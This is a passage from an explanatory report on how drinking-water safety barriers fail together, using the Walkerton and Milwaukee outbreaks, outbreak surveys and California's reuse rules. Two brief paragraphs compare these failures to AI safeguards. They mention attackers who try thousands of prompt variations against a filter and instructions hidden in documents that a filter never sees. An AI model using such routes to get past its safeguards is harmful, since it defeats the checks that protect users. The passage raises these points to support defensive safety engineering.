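Readings from an automatic instrument would not have depended on him. Since 1994, Ontario's guidelines had called for continuous chlorine and turbidity monitors at wells exposed to surface water. The ministry never checked which existing wells this covered, and Well 5 had neither monitor.

### How the warning was delayed

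On 15 May a utility employee took water samples for bacterial testing. The labels named other places, but he probably filled the bottles at the utility's workshop, just downstream of Well 5. On 17 May the laboratory told Stan Koebel that the samples showed heavy contamination with *E. coli*. It didn't tell the ministry or the health unit (the local public health agency). Government laboratories had done most of this testing until 1996, when the province ended the service to save money. The province had made reporting bad results a guideline rather than a legal requirement, and the private laboratory Walkerton used didn't know the guideline existed.

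The health unit first heard of the illnesses on 19 May, from a paediatrician who was treating two children with suspected *E. coli* infections. Its staff asked Koebel about the water twice that day and twice the next, and he reassured them without mentioning the results. They kept looking for contaminated food, the usual source of this strain. Meanwhile, the hospital advised patients with diarrhoea to drink plenty of fluids, which for many meant more tap water. On 21 May, after a laboratory confirmed the strain in a patient, the health unit advised residents to boil their water. It announced the advisory only on local radio, and just 44% of respondents to a later survey said they had known about it.

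Koebel was trying to hide that Well 7 had run without a chlorinator from 3 to 9 May and again from 15 to 19 May, which he knew was unacceptable. Well 7 did not cause the outbreak. Its earlier, unchlorinated water had largely left the pipes by 12 May, and the bacteria were already in the system when the well came back on. Tests of its raw water after the outbreak found no *E. coli*. At most, a working chlorinator there would have added a little disinfectant to water that Well 5 had already contaminated. But O'Connor concluded that the health unit would have issued its advice on 19 May, two days earlier than it did, if Koebel had disclosed either the test results or the missing chlorinator.

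### What Walkerton's barriers had in common

Rain was the most visible common cause, but the utility was another. The same few people set the chlorine dose, measured the residual, kept the log, took the samples and answered the health unit's questions. Monitoring and response are supposed to catch treatment mistakes, but in Walkerton both depended on the people who had made those mistakes and had reason to hide them.

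Those people also believed the source was clean. The belief seems to have been sincere, as the Koebels often drank untreated water at the wells and went on drinking the water during the outbreak. Some residents complained about the taste of chlorine, and if the water was already safe, there seemed to be little harm in using less and little point in measuring it. This resembles the overcompensation Sagan described for nuclear guards, where trust in one safeguard leads people to relax another.

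Budget cuts weakened the outside checks. By 1998–99 the province had cut the environment ministry's budget by more than $200 million and its staff by more than 750, or over 30%. The cuts ended government testing and made thorough inspections less likely, which affected both oversight of the operators and the reporting of bad results to the health unit. But they were only part of the explanation, because the ministry had lost sight of Well 5's weakness during the 1980s and inspectors missed it in 1991 and 1995, before the deepest cuts.

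O'Connor also found that the ministry's failure to require continuous monitors was unrelated to the operators' misconduct. Some of Walkerton's failures therefore shared a cause, while others happened to coincide. Honest daily readings would have partly made up for the missing monitors, and monitors would have made the false readings matter much less.

### What each missing measure would have changed

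The Inquiry judged the effect of each missing measure separately.

| Measure | Inquiry's judgement of its effect |
|---|---|
| Continuous chlorine and turbidity monitors at Well 5 | Would have prevented the outbreak |
| A residual of 0.5 milligrams per litre, maintained throughout | Would have prevented the outbreak for practical purposes |
| Daily chlorine readings | Would probably have revealed the problem within 24 to 48 hours, greatly reducing illness and probably deaths |
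| Proper inspections and follow-up by the ministry | Would have prevented the outbreak or substantially reduced it |
| Boil-water advice on 18 May | Would have avoided 400 to 500 illnesses and possibly one death |
| Boil-water advice on 19 May | Would have avoided 300 to 400 illnesses but probably no deaths |
| A working chlorinator on Well 7 | Would probably have made little difference |

Maintaining the chlorine residual would have required raising the dose as the contamination arrived. The Inquiry thought chlorine demand was probably so high that a dose sufficient on normal days would not have maintained a residual. The operators therefore needed to measure the residual as well as add more chlorine.

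The judgement about continuous monitors assumes that they would have come with an alarm and probably an automatic shut-off, because nobody staffed Well 5 around the clock. It also assumes that the town had other water to use, but the backup wells were in poor condition when they were needed. Well 7 could supply the whole town, but its chlorinator was missing. Well 6 could supply only about half, and an electrical fault apparently stopped it on the evening of 13 May. An automatic shut-off would soon have left Walkerton relying on stored water and an unchlorinated well. Well 7's clean test results suggest that people would still have been much safer, so O'Connor's conclusion is probably right.

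Source protection is harder to judge. In 1978, ministry officials suggested controlling land use around the well. O'Connor found that the town had no legal power to do this, and the discussion was mainly about a different farm from the one the contamination came from.

A criminal court later accepted a different account when the Koebel brothers pleaded guilty to common nuisance. The agreed statement of facts said that even a dramatic increase in chlorine would not have prevented the tragedy. The Hrudeys object that the statement's only authority for this claim was an epidemiologist who had acknowledged not being a specialist in disinfection. Their argument is stronger because, even if no practical dose could have kept up with the contamination, a competent operator who saw a chlorine reading of zero on 13 May would have known to shut the well.

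### Milwaukee, 1993

Milwaukee took its water from Lake Michigan and treated it at a northern and a southern plant. Both added chlorine and a coagulant, which makes particles clump together, then let the clumps settle and passed the water through sand filters. In late March and early April 1993, the southern plant let through *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that causes severe watery diarrhoea and can kill people with weak immune systems.

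The parasite leaves an infected body as an oocyst, a dormant form with a tough wall that protects it from chlorine. Ozone can break down this wall, but neither plant used ozone at the time. Marsh (2023), in *Public Water Supply Contamination*, gives the diameter of oocysts as 3 to 6 thousandths of a millimetre, much smaller than the gaps between grains of sand. A filter catches them reliably only if a coagulant has first made them stick to other particles or to the sand. Settling also depends on the coagulant, because a single oocyst sinks very slowly. The National Research Council therefore would not count settling and filtration as independent. The plant had both chlorine and particle removal to protect against bacteria, but its protection against *Cryptosporidium* depended almost entirely on getting the coagulant dose right.

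The coagulant dose was hard to get right that spring. In September 1992 both plants had replaced alum, their long-used coagulant, with polyaluminium chloride. Alum makes water more acidic, and officials worried that acidic water would dissolve lead and copper from old pipes. The switch was meant to reduce this chemical hazard, but it left operators with little experience of a step that controlled microbial hazards. Haycock (2025), in *How the outbreak of disease changed the way we engineer water*, also quotes the investigators' finding that a monitor meant to help staff adjust the coagulant was not in use because it had been installed incorrectly.

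The plants also saved money by recycling the water they used to flush their filters. This returned whatever the sand had caught to the start of the process, where it could build up and later get through the filters.

Conditions outside the plant were unusually bad. Deep snow melted quickly over frozen ground, and rainfall between 21 March and 20 April exceeded the 1929 record by 30%. Storm sewers overflowed, and sewage that had been disinfected but not fully treated entered the lake. Unusual winds pushed the dirty water towards the southern plant's intake. Each infected person could then excrete billions of oocysts into the sewers, adding to the load on the plant.

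The evidence that the storms overwhelmed the filters is mixed. Davis, Mac Kenzie and Addiss, who investigated the outbreak, report in the same National Academies publication that they found no correlation between the turbidity of the untreated water and that of the treated water. Dirtier lake water alone therefore does not explain why the filters did badly on particular days. The northern plant used the same treatment process and had also changed its coagulant and recycled its flushing water, but its treated water stayed much clearer. Its intake was in a different part of the lake. The investigators could not determine how much each factor contributed, or exactly how the oocysts got from the sewers to the intake.

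### What the turbidity readings showed

Water becomes visibly cloudy at about 5 nephelometric turbidity units (NTU). In the ten years to January 1993, the southern plant's treated water never exceeded 0.4 NTU. From 23 March to 1 April the daily maximum was at least 0.45 NTU, and it reached 1.7 NTU on 28 and 30 March. Operators adjusted the dose and the water improved. They switched back to alum on 2 April, and turbidity rose again, reaching 1.5 NTU on 5 April.

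Even with these readings, the treated water met the state and federal standards then in force. The plant measured turbidity every eight hours, the minimum the authorities allowed, and was not operating instruments that could measure it continuously. A later federal rule, which Haycock summarises, requires 95% of each month's readings to be at or below 0.3 NTU and none to exceed 1 NTU. The peaks in March and April 1993 would have violated that rule.

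The readings could have served as a warning at the time. Turbidity passed its ten-year maximum about two weeks before officials told residents to boil water, and four days later it was more than four times that maximum. But people in the industry saw turbidity mainly as a matter of appearance, and few thought of it as a sign of parasites. The plant's bacterial tests were also reassuring. They found no coliforms, presumably because the chlorine was still killing bacteria, though not the oocysts.

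Turbidity was still an imperfect guide. More people than expected had fallen ill before 23 March, so some oocysts had probably reached the public before the water became cloudier. The investigators also cited an English outbreak in which turbidity stayed below 0.5 NTU. *Dose-response relationships for environmentally mediated infectious disease transmission models* notes that turbidity generally tracks pathogens poorly, but tracks them much better when the same event raises both. A turbidity alarm in Milwaukee could have shortened the outbreak without detecting its start.

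Nobody was testing the tap water for *Cryptosporidium*, so investigators tested large blocks of ice that a manufacturer in southern Milwaukee had kept because they were too cloudy to sell for sculpture. Meltwater from ice made on 25 March contained about 13 oocysts per 100 litres. At that concentration, someone who drank a litre a day for 13 days would have swallowed fewer than two oocysts. In a later experiment, a dose of about ten oocysts of the human-adapted species made half the volunteers ill. Freezing destroys oocysts, so the tap water probably contained many more than the ice.

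### How Milwaukee found out

Milwaukee's health department learned of the outbreak on 5 April from reports that many workers and schoolchildren were absent with diarrhoea. Pharmacies were running out of medicine, and one hospital had tested more than 200 patients for bacteria over the weekend without a positive result. Complaints to the water utility had also risen sharply, but nobody had a system for analysing them.

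Between 1 March and 6 April, laboratories ran only 42 tests for the parasite, nearly all on people with HIV. Almost a third of the tests were positive. According to the *Encyclopedia of Milwaukee*, officials were still denying on 6 April that the illness was connected to the water. But the city's laboratory director had noticed the turbidity peaks while reviewing the plant's data, and he remembered a similar outbreak in Georgia. He tested stored stool samples for the parasite. By the next afternoon, laboratories had found it in samples from eight adults, and the mayor advised people to boil their water that evening.

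The investigators then found strong evidence against the southern plant. Nursing homes already kept daily records of diarrhoea, and their residents rarely drank water from elsewhere. Cases rose sharply in homes supplied by the southern plant, but not in those supplied by the northern one. A southern home with its own well saw no increase. Among the residents with diarrhoea who were tested, 35 of 69 in the south had the parasite, compared with none of 12 in the north.

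### How many people fell ill or died

*A massive outbreak in Milwaukee of cryptosporidium infection* (Mac Kenzie et al., 1994) estimated that the outbreak gave 403,000 people watery diarrhoea. The investigators telephoned households in Milwaukee and the surrounding counties and asked about illness in March and April. Of 1,663 people, 26% reportedly had watery diarrhoea. They subtracted 0.5% for cases that would have happened anyway and applied the result to the area's whole population.

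Critics question how well people remember diarrhoea after an outbreak has been in the news. *Community survey of self-reported gastroenteritis undertaken during an outbreak of cryptosporidiosis* notes that laboratories confirmed only about 739 of Milwaukee's cases, and that the survey may have overestimated the total. Hunter and Syed (2001), in *Community surveys of self-reported diarrhoea can dramatically overestimate the size of outbreaks*, tested the method during an outbreak in north-west England by surveying four towns in the affected area and four outside it. People in the unaffected towns reported slightly more diarrhoea than people in the affected towns, although the difference was not statistically significant. A survey of the affected towns alone would have counted much ordinary illness as part of the outbreak.

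The Milwaukee estimate is sensitive to this problem, since each percentage point added to the 0.5% background would remove about 16,000 cases. A background of 10% would reduce the total to roughly 250,000, which would still be an enormous outbreak. Faulty memory also can't easily explain why 52% of people in homes supplied mainly by the southern plant reported illness, compared with 26% in the north, or why the nursing homes' own records showed the same pattern. Blood samples suggest that infection was more widespread than illness. The share of tested children from southern Milwaukee with antibodies to the parasite rose from 7% before the outbreak to about 80% afterwards.

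Death counts also differ. Davis, Mac Kenzie and Addiss attribute 69 deaths to the outbreak, based mainly on death certificates, and most of those people had HIV or AIDS. The overview to their account gives at least 50, Scientific American's *U.S. Drinking-Water Systems Still Haven't Defeated This Nasty Parasite* gives at least 100, and WUWM, a Milwaukee radio station, gives 104. Many of the dead were already seriously ill, so it is hard to tell which deaths the parasite caused. The figure of 69 has the clearest published basis.

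### Four kinds of barrier failure

| | Walkerton, 2000 | Milwaukee, 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | *E. coli* O157:H7 and *Campylobacter* | *Cryptosporidium* |
| Source | Manure reached a shallow well | Lake water near the intake contained oocysts, probably from sewage |
| Particle removal | None | Settling and filtration both relied on a poorly controlled coagulant |
| Disinfection | Contamination used up the chlorine | Chlorine could not kill the oocysts |
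| Checks on treatment | Staff invented chlorine readings; no continuous monitors | Staff measured turbidity every eight hours; continuous monitors were not in operation |
| Tests of the finished water | Found *E. coli*, but only the manager was told | Found no coliforms; nobody tested for the parasite |
| Time from contamination to boil-water advice | About 9 days | About 14 days |
| People ill | More than 2,300 | An estimated 403,000 |
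| Deaths | 7 | 69 in the best-documented count |

The word "failed" covers several different problems here, and they need different remedies.

Some barriers were missing. Walkerton had no filter and no protected land around Well 5, and Milwaukee had no routine test for *Cryptosporidium*. An inspector can find missing barriers even in dry weather by comparing what a system has with what it needs.

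The chlorine at Well 5 had worked for years, at least well enough to produce mostly clean samples, until the contaminant load exceeded its capacity. Engineers can't tell from routine results how close a barrier is to that point. They have to test it under heavy loads or calculate its limit.

Milwaukee's chlorine was probably working as designed throughout the outbreak, but it was ineffective against the oocysts, and more of it would have made little difference. Its miss rate was low for bacteria but close to 100% for oocysts, so an average of the two would not have helped the city assess either risk. Milwaukee needed a different barrier, and it later added ozone at both plants.

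Finally, a barrier can fail without anyone measuring the failure. This often accompanies one of the other problems, as it did at Well 5, where the chlorine was both overwhelmed and unmeasured. The missing measurement allowed bacteria to keep coming for days, though it wasn't what let them in. Milwaukee's filters are a borderline case because staff did measure the turbidity, but nobody treated the numbers as an alarm, so the effect was much the same.

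AI safeguards could fail in each of these ways. A runtime filter may be missing from a downloaded model, let through an attacker who tries thousands of variations, never receive instructions hidden in a document, or stop working after a software update without anyone noticing. Saying only that "the filter failed" would not tell a developer which of these problems to fix.

### What two outbreaks can prove

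The Milwaukee outbreak showed that a water treatment plant can meet the standards in force and still make a large part of a city ill. *Outbreak of waterborne cryptosporidiosis associated with low oocyst concentrations* describes a later British outbreak linked to another plant that met its regulatory requirements.

These two cases cannot show how often barriers fail, because investigators chose them after a disaster. Walkerton's staff had skipped chlorine readings for more than 20 years before May 2000. The practice might seem almost certain to cause deaths to someone who looked only at that month, and harmless to someone who looked only at the previous two decades. Estimating the risk requires surveys of many water systems, including ones where little went wrong.

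Case histories also vary in how well they establish causes. The evidence against Milwaukee's southern plant is very strong because the city's other plant provided a natural comparison. Walkerton could not be compared with a second town that had the same rain and a working monitor, so the Inquiry's judgements about what would have happened there rest on expert reasoning in hindsight. That reasoning is most convincing for the continuous monitors because the mechanism is simple. When the chlorine runs out, the reading falls and the pump stops.

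### Operational monitoring at Well 5

Testing the finished water was too slow to protect Walkerton. Staff took the samples on 15 May, three days after the contamination probably began, and the results arrived on 17 May. Well 5 had been off for two days by then, and many people had already drunk the water. Operational monitoring, which checks the barrier itself, could have alerted staff while the bacteria were still entering the well. The Inquiry estimated that continuous monitors would have prevented all of the more than 2,300 illnesses, whereas acting on the laboratory results by 19 May would have prevented only about one in six.

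Well 5 also shows that requiring monitoring is not enough. The utility had a daily check on paper, which the ministry knew about and accepted. The check failed because operators could invent the results without anyone comparing them with other records, such as how much chlorine the utility used. A continuous monitor with a shut-off removes much of that opportunity if someone keeps it working. In Milwaukee, the turbidity monitors that could have helped were not operating.

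Both places changed their approach after the outbreaks. According to the province's *Part One Recommendations*, the Inquiry recommended that Ontario require continuous chlorine and turbidity monitors at all wells exposed to surface water. Milwaukee fitted every filter with a continuous turbidity monitor, an alarm and an automatic shut-off at 0.3 NTU, less than a fifth of the turbidity its water had reached in March 1993.

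## Surveys of many outbreaks: how often more than one barrier failed

Walkerton and Milwaukee were far larger than most outbreaks. Ligon and Bartram (2016), in *Literature Review of Associations among Attributes of Reported Drinking Water Disease Outbreaks*, collected 1,519 outbreaks from 1854 to 2010 and found a median of 49 people ill per outbreak. Milwaukee alone accounted for more than 60% of the cases they recorded for the 1990s. But both outbreaks began in a much more common way, when polluted source water reached treatment that could not make it safe.

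### Failures counted by barrier

In 2002, Steve Hrudey and colleagues compared 19 outbreaks in six countries. The Walkerton Inquiry's *A Multi-Barrier Approach to Drinking Water Safety* summarises their counts.

| Barrier | What went wrong | Outbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Source protection | Heavy precipitation polluted the source | 9 |
| Source protection | Poorly located intake | 2 |
| Source protection | Local geographical problem | 3 |
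| Treatment | Filtration failure | 3 |
| Treatment | No disinfection, or too little | 5 |
| Secure distribution | Distribution system failure | 6 |
| Monitoring | Monitoring failure | 2 |
| Response | Inappropriate response to adverse conditions | 5 |

These add up to 35 failures, or about 1.8 per outbreak. O'Connor concluded that an outbreak usually takes more than one failed barrier. The average is consistent with that, but it doesn't show which failures happened together. Some outbreaks may have had four and others only one.

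*Risk management for assuring safe drinking water* (Hrudey, Hrudey and Pollard, 2006) drew on more than 70 case studies of outbreaks in 15 affluent countries. In all six outbreaks that killed people, more than one thing had gone wrong, often after years of weaknesses that were known or could have been found. In Drumheller, Alberta, in 1983, a sewage pump failed and raw sewage spilled upstream of the drinking water intake. The same municipality ran the pump station and the waterworks, but nobody warned the waterworks. Advice to boil water came almost five days after the first signs of illness.

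### A fault tree for 61 outbreaks

The most detailed counts come from Helen Risebro and colleagues, who searched for outbreaks of intestinal illness linked to public water supplies in the European Union between 1990 and 2004. They found 86, of which 61 had enough information about causes to analyse. Their first results appeared in *Quantitative Microbial Risk Assessment in the Water Safety Plan*, a book edited by Medema, Loret and colleagues (2006).

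They used a fault tree, a diagram that starts with an unwanted event at the top and works down to its basic causes. Branches meet at AND gates, which require every event below them to happen, or OR gates, which require only one. In a simplified tree for drinking water, contaminated water leaves the plant if the source water is polluted AND treatment fails. Tap water is contaminated if contaminated water leaves the plant OR the pipes are breached.

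Risebro and colleagues used a fault tree to classify the causes of past outbreaks, rather than giving each event a probability as engineers usually do. They grouped 32 basic causes, such as livestock near the source or a temporary filter failure, under source, treatment, distribution and detection (which included response). Seven specialists from five countries then divided 100 points among the causes of each outbreak, according to how much each cause had contributed. Ligon and Bartram instead describe a consensus of three people, so the procedure may have changed before the final paper.

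| Where the failure occurred | Outbreaks, out of 61 | Average points when it occurred | Share of all points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 41 | 50.5 | 34% |
| Treatment | 41 | 49.0 | 33% |
| Distribution | 19 | 87.4 | 27% |
| Detection | 16 | 22.6 | 6% |

Later reviews quote two different figures for source and treatment failures. Ligon and Bartram give 41 of 61 outbreaks, which is the number with a source failure and, coincidentally, also the number with a treatment failure. Figueras and Borrego (2010), in *New Perspectives in Monitoring Drinking Water Microbial Quality*, give 34 of 61 and describe it as the number in which source and treatment failed "independently or together". That wording is wrong, because *Fault tree analysis of the causes of waterborne outbreaks* (Risebro, Doria and colleagues, 2007) reports that both failed together in 34 outbreaks.

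It follows that seven outbreaks had a source failure without a treatment failure, and seven had the reverse. In total, 48 had at least one of the two. The other 13 had neither and presumably began in the pipes, since poor detection cannot contaminate water by itself.

More than one barrier therefore failed in at least 34 of the 61 outbreaks, or 56%. Risebro and colleagues also report an average of 3.25 causes per outbreak, but several causes can belong to the same barrier. Rain and livestock, for example, are two causes that both belong to the source. Adding up the second column of the table and dividing by 61 gives about 1.9 failed barriers per outbreak, close to the figure from Hrudey's 19 outbreaks.

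In many of these joint failures, one barrier had been inadequate long before the outbreak. The most common treatment problem, found in 38% of outbreaks, was chronic filtration failure, or filtration that had been inadequate for a long time. The plant got by until it faced contamination it could not remove. Some operators had given groundwater little treatment because they thought it was purer than surface water, much as the Koebels did in Walkerton.

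The specialists gave detection a low score, but they were judging how much each failure contributed to an outbreak, not what would have prevented it. The lack of monitors didn't contaminate Walkerton's water, but the Inquiry thought that having them would have prevented the outbreak.

### Heavy rain

Rain contributed to 44% of the 61 European outbreaks, and heavy precipitation to nine of Hrudey's 19. In 11 of 31 European *Cryptosporidium* outbreaks, rain and livestock near the source coincided with missing or inadequate filtration. Figueras and Borrego cite measurements showing that faecal bacteria, *Giardia* and *Cryptosporidium* increase considerably in source water during extreme runoff. *Drinking-water safety* (2008), a review of outbreaks over several decades, found that they often followed a sudden change, such as heavy rain, snowmelt or altered treatment.

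None of these counts shows how much rain raises the risk, because that also depends on how often it rains as heavily without an outbreak. Suppose that 5% of all weeks are as wet as the ones before the rain-related outbreaks. An outbreak would then be about 15 times as likely after a wet week as after a dry one:

(44% ÷ 5%) ÷ (56% ÷ 95%) ≈ 15

If 44% of all weeks were that wet, rain would make no difference. To find the true ratio, researchers need to compare the rainfall before each outbreak with rainfall in the same place at times when nobody fell ill.

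The European specialists also gave rain only 18 points on average when it played a part, compared with 59 for a temporary filtration failure. Rain was often a contributor but seldom the main one, probably because other barriers stood between the river and the tap. The survey recorded rain only as a problem with the source, whereas in the storm-day calculation bad weather made both treatment barriers worse. The survey supports the idea that storms send more pathogens to the plant, but it is weaker evidence that they also stop the plant from working.

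### When one late breach is enough

In the 19 outbreaks with distribution failures, by contrast, Risebro and colleagues found that these failures were often the only cause, which is why they averaged 87 points out of 100. This is mostly because source protection and filtration come before the pipes, so they can do nothing about sewage that enters later. Only a chlorine residual travels with the water.

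The waterworks in Røros, Norway, drew high-quality groundwater from two well-protected wells and delivered it to 3,600 people without disinfecting it. Norway requires two independent barriers, but it may exempt well-protected groundwater from treatment because the ground filters it, if the supplier has disinfection equipment ready for emergencies.

In May 2007, many people in Røros developed *Campylobacter* infections. For *A large waterborne outbreak of campylobacteriosis in Norway*, Jakopanec, Borgen and colleagues (2008) telephoned random households there and in neighbouring Holtålen, which had a separate water supply. In Røros 42% of people had been ill, compared with 3% in Holtålen. Among those questioned in detail, people who drank more glasses of tap water each day were more likely to have been ill, and the five who drank none stayed well.

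The weakness was in the pipes, some of which dated from 1910. One stretch of main was wooden, and 40% of the water leaked out before reaching customers. Such leaks let dirty water in when the pressure drops. On 30 April workers closed a main to replace a broken pipe and didn't maintain the pressure. On 3 May a slaughterhouse noticed low pressure. The investigators couldn't tell which event let the bacteria in. Routine samples on 24 April and 8 May were satisfactory, but nobody took the samples due on 1 May because it was a public holiday.

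A Finnish outbreak in October 2016 shows how a hidden fault can become harmful when a visible one occurs. *Two Drinking Water Outbreaks Caused by Wastewater Intrusion Including Sapovirus in Finland* describes an underground maintenance chamber that held air valves for both a drinking water pipe and a sewage pipe. Sewage had leaked into the chamber, and when a pipe broke at a road construction site, the pressure fell and the drinking water valve sucked the sewage in. Workers repaired the break immediately, but nobody found the problem in the chamber for six days.

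In August 2016, groundwater spread *Campylobacter* through Havelock North, New Zealand, where the water supply had no treatment barrier. *Common themes contributing to recent drinking water disease outbreaks in affluent nations* (Hrudey and Hrudey, 2019) gives 5,500 cases and four deaths, while other estimates exceed 8,000 cases. New Zealand's suppliers had been writing water safety plans, which assess the risks from source to tap, since 2005. *When the implementation of water safety plans fail* found that the team behind Havelock North's plan had underestimated the danger of contamination and overestimated how secure the supply was. A 2012 outbreak of the same infection in Darfield had shocked the authorities but, according to *Water borne illnesses in Aotearoa* (Teen, 2024), did not lead to nationwide change.

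Havelock North had either one failure or two, depending on whether an absent barrier counts as a failed one. That choice considerably affects the surveys' counts because untreated supplies are common among outbreaks, making up 46% of Ligon and Bartram's collection. *A Systematic Review of Waterborne Disease Outbreaks* covers 293 outbreaks in small American and Canadian systems. Of the 99 reports that mentioned treatment, 70 described systems without any.

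### Plumbing inside buildings

Kunz, Lawinger and colleagues (2024), in *Surveillance of Waterborne Disease Outbreaks Associated with Drinking Water*, counted 214 outbreaks in the United States between 2015 and 2020. Health officials listed 454 contributing factors, and 287 of these (63%) were in a building's own plumbing or at the point of use, after the water had left the public pipes.

*Legionella* caused 184 of the outbreaks and 86 of the 88 deaths. These bacteria grow in the slimy layer inside pipes, especially where water stands still or the disinfectant has run out, and they infect people who breathe in droplets from showers and similar fixtures. This hazard can develop after water leaves the treatment plant, even if treatment there worked perfectly. Intestinal infections accounted for only 24 outbreaks but 61% of illnesses.

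Risebro and colleagues counted only intestinal illness in the European study, so *Legionella* would not have appeared in their figures however common it was. Failures may therefore not have moved from treatment plants to buildings since then.

According to *The European Union One Health 2022 Zoonoses Report*, 13 member states reported 41 waterborne outbreaks in 2022, with 1,958 cases and no deaths. The other 14 may have had safer water, or they may have been worse at detecting outbreaks.

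### What outbreak surveys leave out

The number of outbreaks recorded in a place depends partly on how actively officials look for them. Colorado received federal money for outbreak reporting from 1980 to 1983, and its recorded outbreaks rose from 2.0 a year to 4.5. Ligon and Bartram found very few outbreaks with fewer than ten cases, probably because small ones escape notice. They also warn that many reports name a single cause when there were several. Risebro and colleagues found 30 further Swedish outbreaks, each with at most one recorded cause. For 57% of them, that cause was contaminated raw water that had passed through the waterworks, which suggests that treatment had also failed or was missing.

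Surveys of outbreaks, like the two case histories, include only failures that made people ill, and better reporting would not fix this. In a hypothetical 100,000 days of records from plants with two barriers, each barrier fails on 1,000 days, and people fall ill only when both fail at once. The table compares independent barriers with barriers that share a common cause of failure as strong as the storms in the earlier calculation.

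| | Independent barriers | Barriers with a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Days when only the first fails | 990 | 840 |
| Days when only the second fails | 990 | 840 |
| Days when both fail, causing an outbreak | 10 | 160 |
| Share of outbreaks in which both failed | 100% | 100% |

A researcher who studied only the outbreaks would find that both barriers had failed every time, whether or not they were independent. To tell whether they were independent, the researcher would also need the first two rows, which cover days when nothing seemed to happen, and the total number of days.

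The European figures can mislead in the same way. Across the 61 outbreaks, the correlation between source and treatment failures is about 0.48, but selecting only outbreaks could produce this result without a common cause. Pollution at the source usually makes people ill only if treatment also fails, while sewage that enters the pipes can make them ill without either failure.

Some studies start with ordinary households, so they can detect harm outside recognised outbreaks, but they don't record which barriers were working. Medema and colleagues describe a trial in Melbourne that gave 600 households either a real water filter or a sham one, without telling them which. After 68 weeks, the two groups had almost the same rate of stomach illness, so the city's tap water was probably causing little of it. In a British study, people whose water had lost pressure had about 12 times the odds of reporting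 diarrhoea (plausible range 3.5 to 45).

Measuring how barriers fail together would require following a fixed group of water systems whether or not anyone fell ill. Each system would log the weather and every time the chlorine residual fell too low, the turbidity rose too high or the pipes lost pressure. Researchers could then fill in all the rows of the table. Collecting 100,000 days of records in a year would take about 274 plants, and researchers should expect only ten joint failures in those records if the barriers were independent. They would also have to check for false alarms. In 1998, Sydney told residents to boil their water because of test results that, by one account Hrudey and colleagues cite, were wrong.

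AI developers could collect the equivalent data more easily, because they can run a request through every safeguard even after one has flagged it. If the system stops checking at the first flag, developers never learn whether the next safeguard would also have caught the request.

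## Engineering rules: how water regulators credit barriers, and what AI safety frameworks require

Regulators can't wait for 100,000 days of records before deciding whether a treatment plant is safe, so they write design rules that leave a margin for failures nobody has measured. The most demanding of these rules cover potable reuse, which turns treated sewage into drinking water. Source protection does little when the source is sewage, so nearly all the safety has to come from treatment and checks on treatment.

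### Removing the strongest barrier

The National Research Council's strongest-barrier test checks whether a plant still meets its target without its best step, so the result depends on how engineers set that target. One of the Council's hypothetical microbes, pathogen C, enters the plant at a concentration of 100, and its safe level is 0.00001. The Council divides the safe level by a safety factor of 1,000, which makes the goal 0.00000001. Reaching that goal from 100 requires a 10-log reduction.

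| Step | Plant without membranes | Plant with membranes |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional filtration | 0.3 | none |
| Activated carbon | 0.3 | none |
| Microfiltration (a fine membrane) | none | 5.0 |
| Reverse osmosis (a much finer membrane) | none | 5.0 |
| Advanced oxidation (highly reactive chemicals) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Ultraviolet light | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Chlorine | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 7.6 | 17.0 |
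| Total without the strongest step | 4.6 | 12.0 |
| Compared with the 10-log target | about 5 short | 2 to spare |

Without the safety factor, the target would be 7-log. The plant without membranes would meet that target on an ordinary day but would still fail the test. The membrane plant fails for a different microbe, pathogen D, which chlorine doesn't affect. The target for pathogen D is 9-log, and the plant provides 12.5-log normally but only 7.5-log if one membrane stops working.

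### How California arrived at 20, 14 and 15 logs

Direct potable reuse sends treated wastewater straight to a drinking water plant or into the pipes. Older schemes first store the water in a reservoir or underground, which gives operators time to discover a mistake. California's rules for direct reuse took effect on 1 October 2024, according to the State Water Board's *Direct Potable Reuse Regulations (SBDDW-23-001)*.

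The rules start from a tolerable risk of one infection a year per 10,000 people, or about 2.7 in 10 million per person per day. In its 2023 statement of reasons, the California State Water Board assumes that everyone drinks two litres a day. It uses dose-response curves, which relate the number of organisms swallowed to the chance of infection, to find the highest concentration that keeps the risk tolerable. It then compares this with the highest concentration expected in raw sewage to calculate the necessary reduction.

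| | Viruses | *Giardia* | *Cryptosporidium* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest density in sewage, per litre | 1,000,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Tolerable density in drinking water, per litre | 0.00000033 | 0.0000068 | 0.00000014 |
| Calculated reduction | 15.5-log | 10.2-log | 10.9-log |
| Reduction the Board requires | 16-log | 10-log | 11-log |
| Extra for treatment failures | 4-log | 4-log | 4-log |
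| Design target | 20-log | 14-log | 15-log |

The Board rounded the virus figure up and the *Giardia* figure down, which allows about one and a half times the intended *Giardia* risk when sewage is most contaminated. The extra four logs more than offset this while everything is working.

Those four logs come from a specific failure. The Board imagines that a power fault turns off every ultraviolet lamp for 15 minutes once a year, removing a process worth 6-log. A million times more pathogens than usual then get past that process. Pecson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2023), in *Science-based pathogen treatment requirements for direct potable reuse*, explain why this doesn't call for six extra logs. A day has 96 periods of 15 minutes, and the other 95 are normal, so the day's average exposure rises by a factor of:

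(95 + 1,000,000) ÷ 96 ≈ 10,400

That is about 4-log. If the lamps stayed off all day, the loss would be the full 6-log.

A plant that barely met California's design target could therefore fail the Council's test. If a 20-log plant loses a 6-log process, it has 14 logs of virus treatment left, two short of the required 16. A plant would need 22, 16 and 17 logs to pass. California accepts two logs less because it expects instruments to detect the failure within 15 minutes.

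The scenario covers only one process, but a power fault could also stop an ozone generator. A complete power cut would probably stop the pumps too, so the plant would produce no water. The dangerous case is a partial fault that disables several treatment steps while water keeps flowing.

### Earning and losing credit

A California plant needs at least four treatment processes that each provide 1-log or more reduction of each type of pathogen. They must include three different mechanisms: a membrane that physically blocks organisms, a chemical disinfectant and ultraviolet light. The Board reasons that a water quality problem that impairs one barrier may not affect a dissimilar one. This diversity requirement is fairly weak, because the three mechanisms need to provide only 3-log in total and similar processes could supply much of the rest.

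Regulators credit no process with more than 6-log, however well it performs in tests. This cap limits how much protection one fault can remove. If a plant relied on a single 10-log process, losing it for 15 minutes would raise the day's exposure by about 8-log, far more than the four spare logs could offset.

Suppliers must also prove each credit with a validation study. They challenge the process with a resistant pathogen or a stand-in for one, using enough of it to measure the reduction they want to claim. They record the conditions that affect the result and identify a continuous measurement that tracks the reduction. For reverse osmosis, operators can compare the organic carbon in the water before and after the membrane. The study must state what changes would require a new validation.

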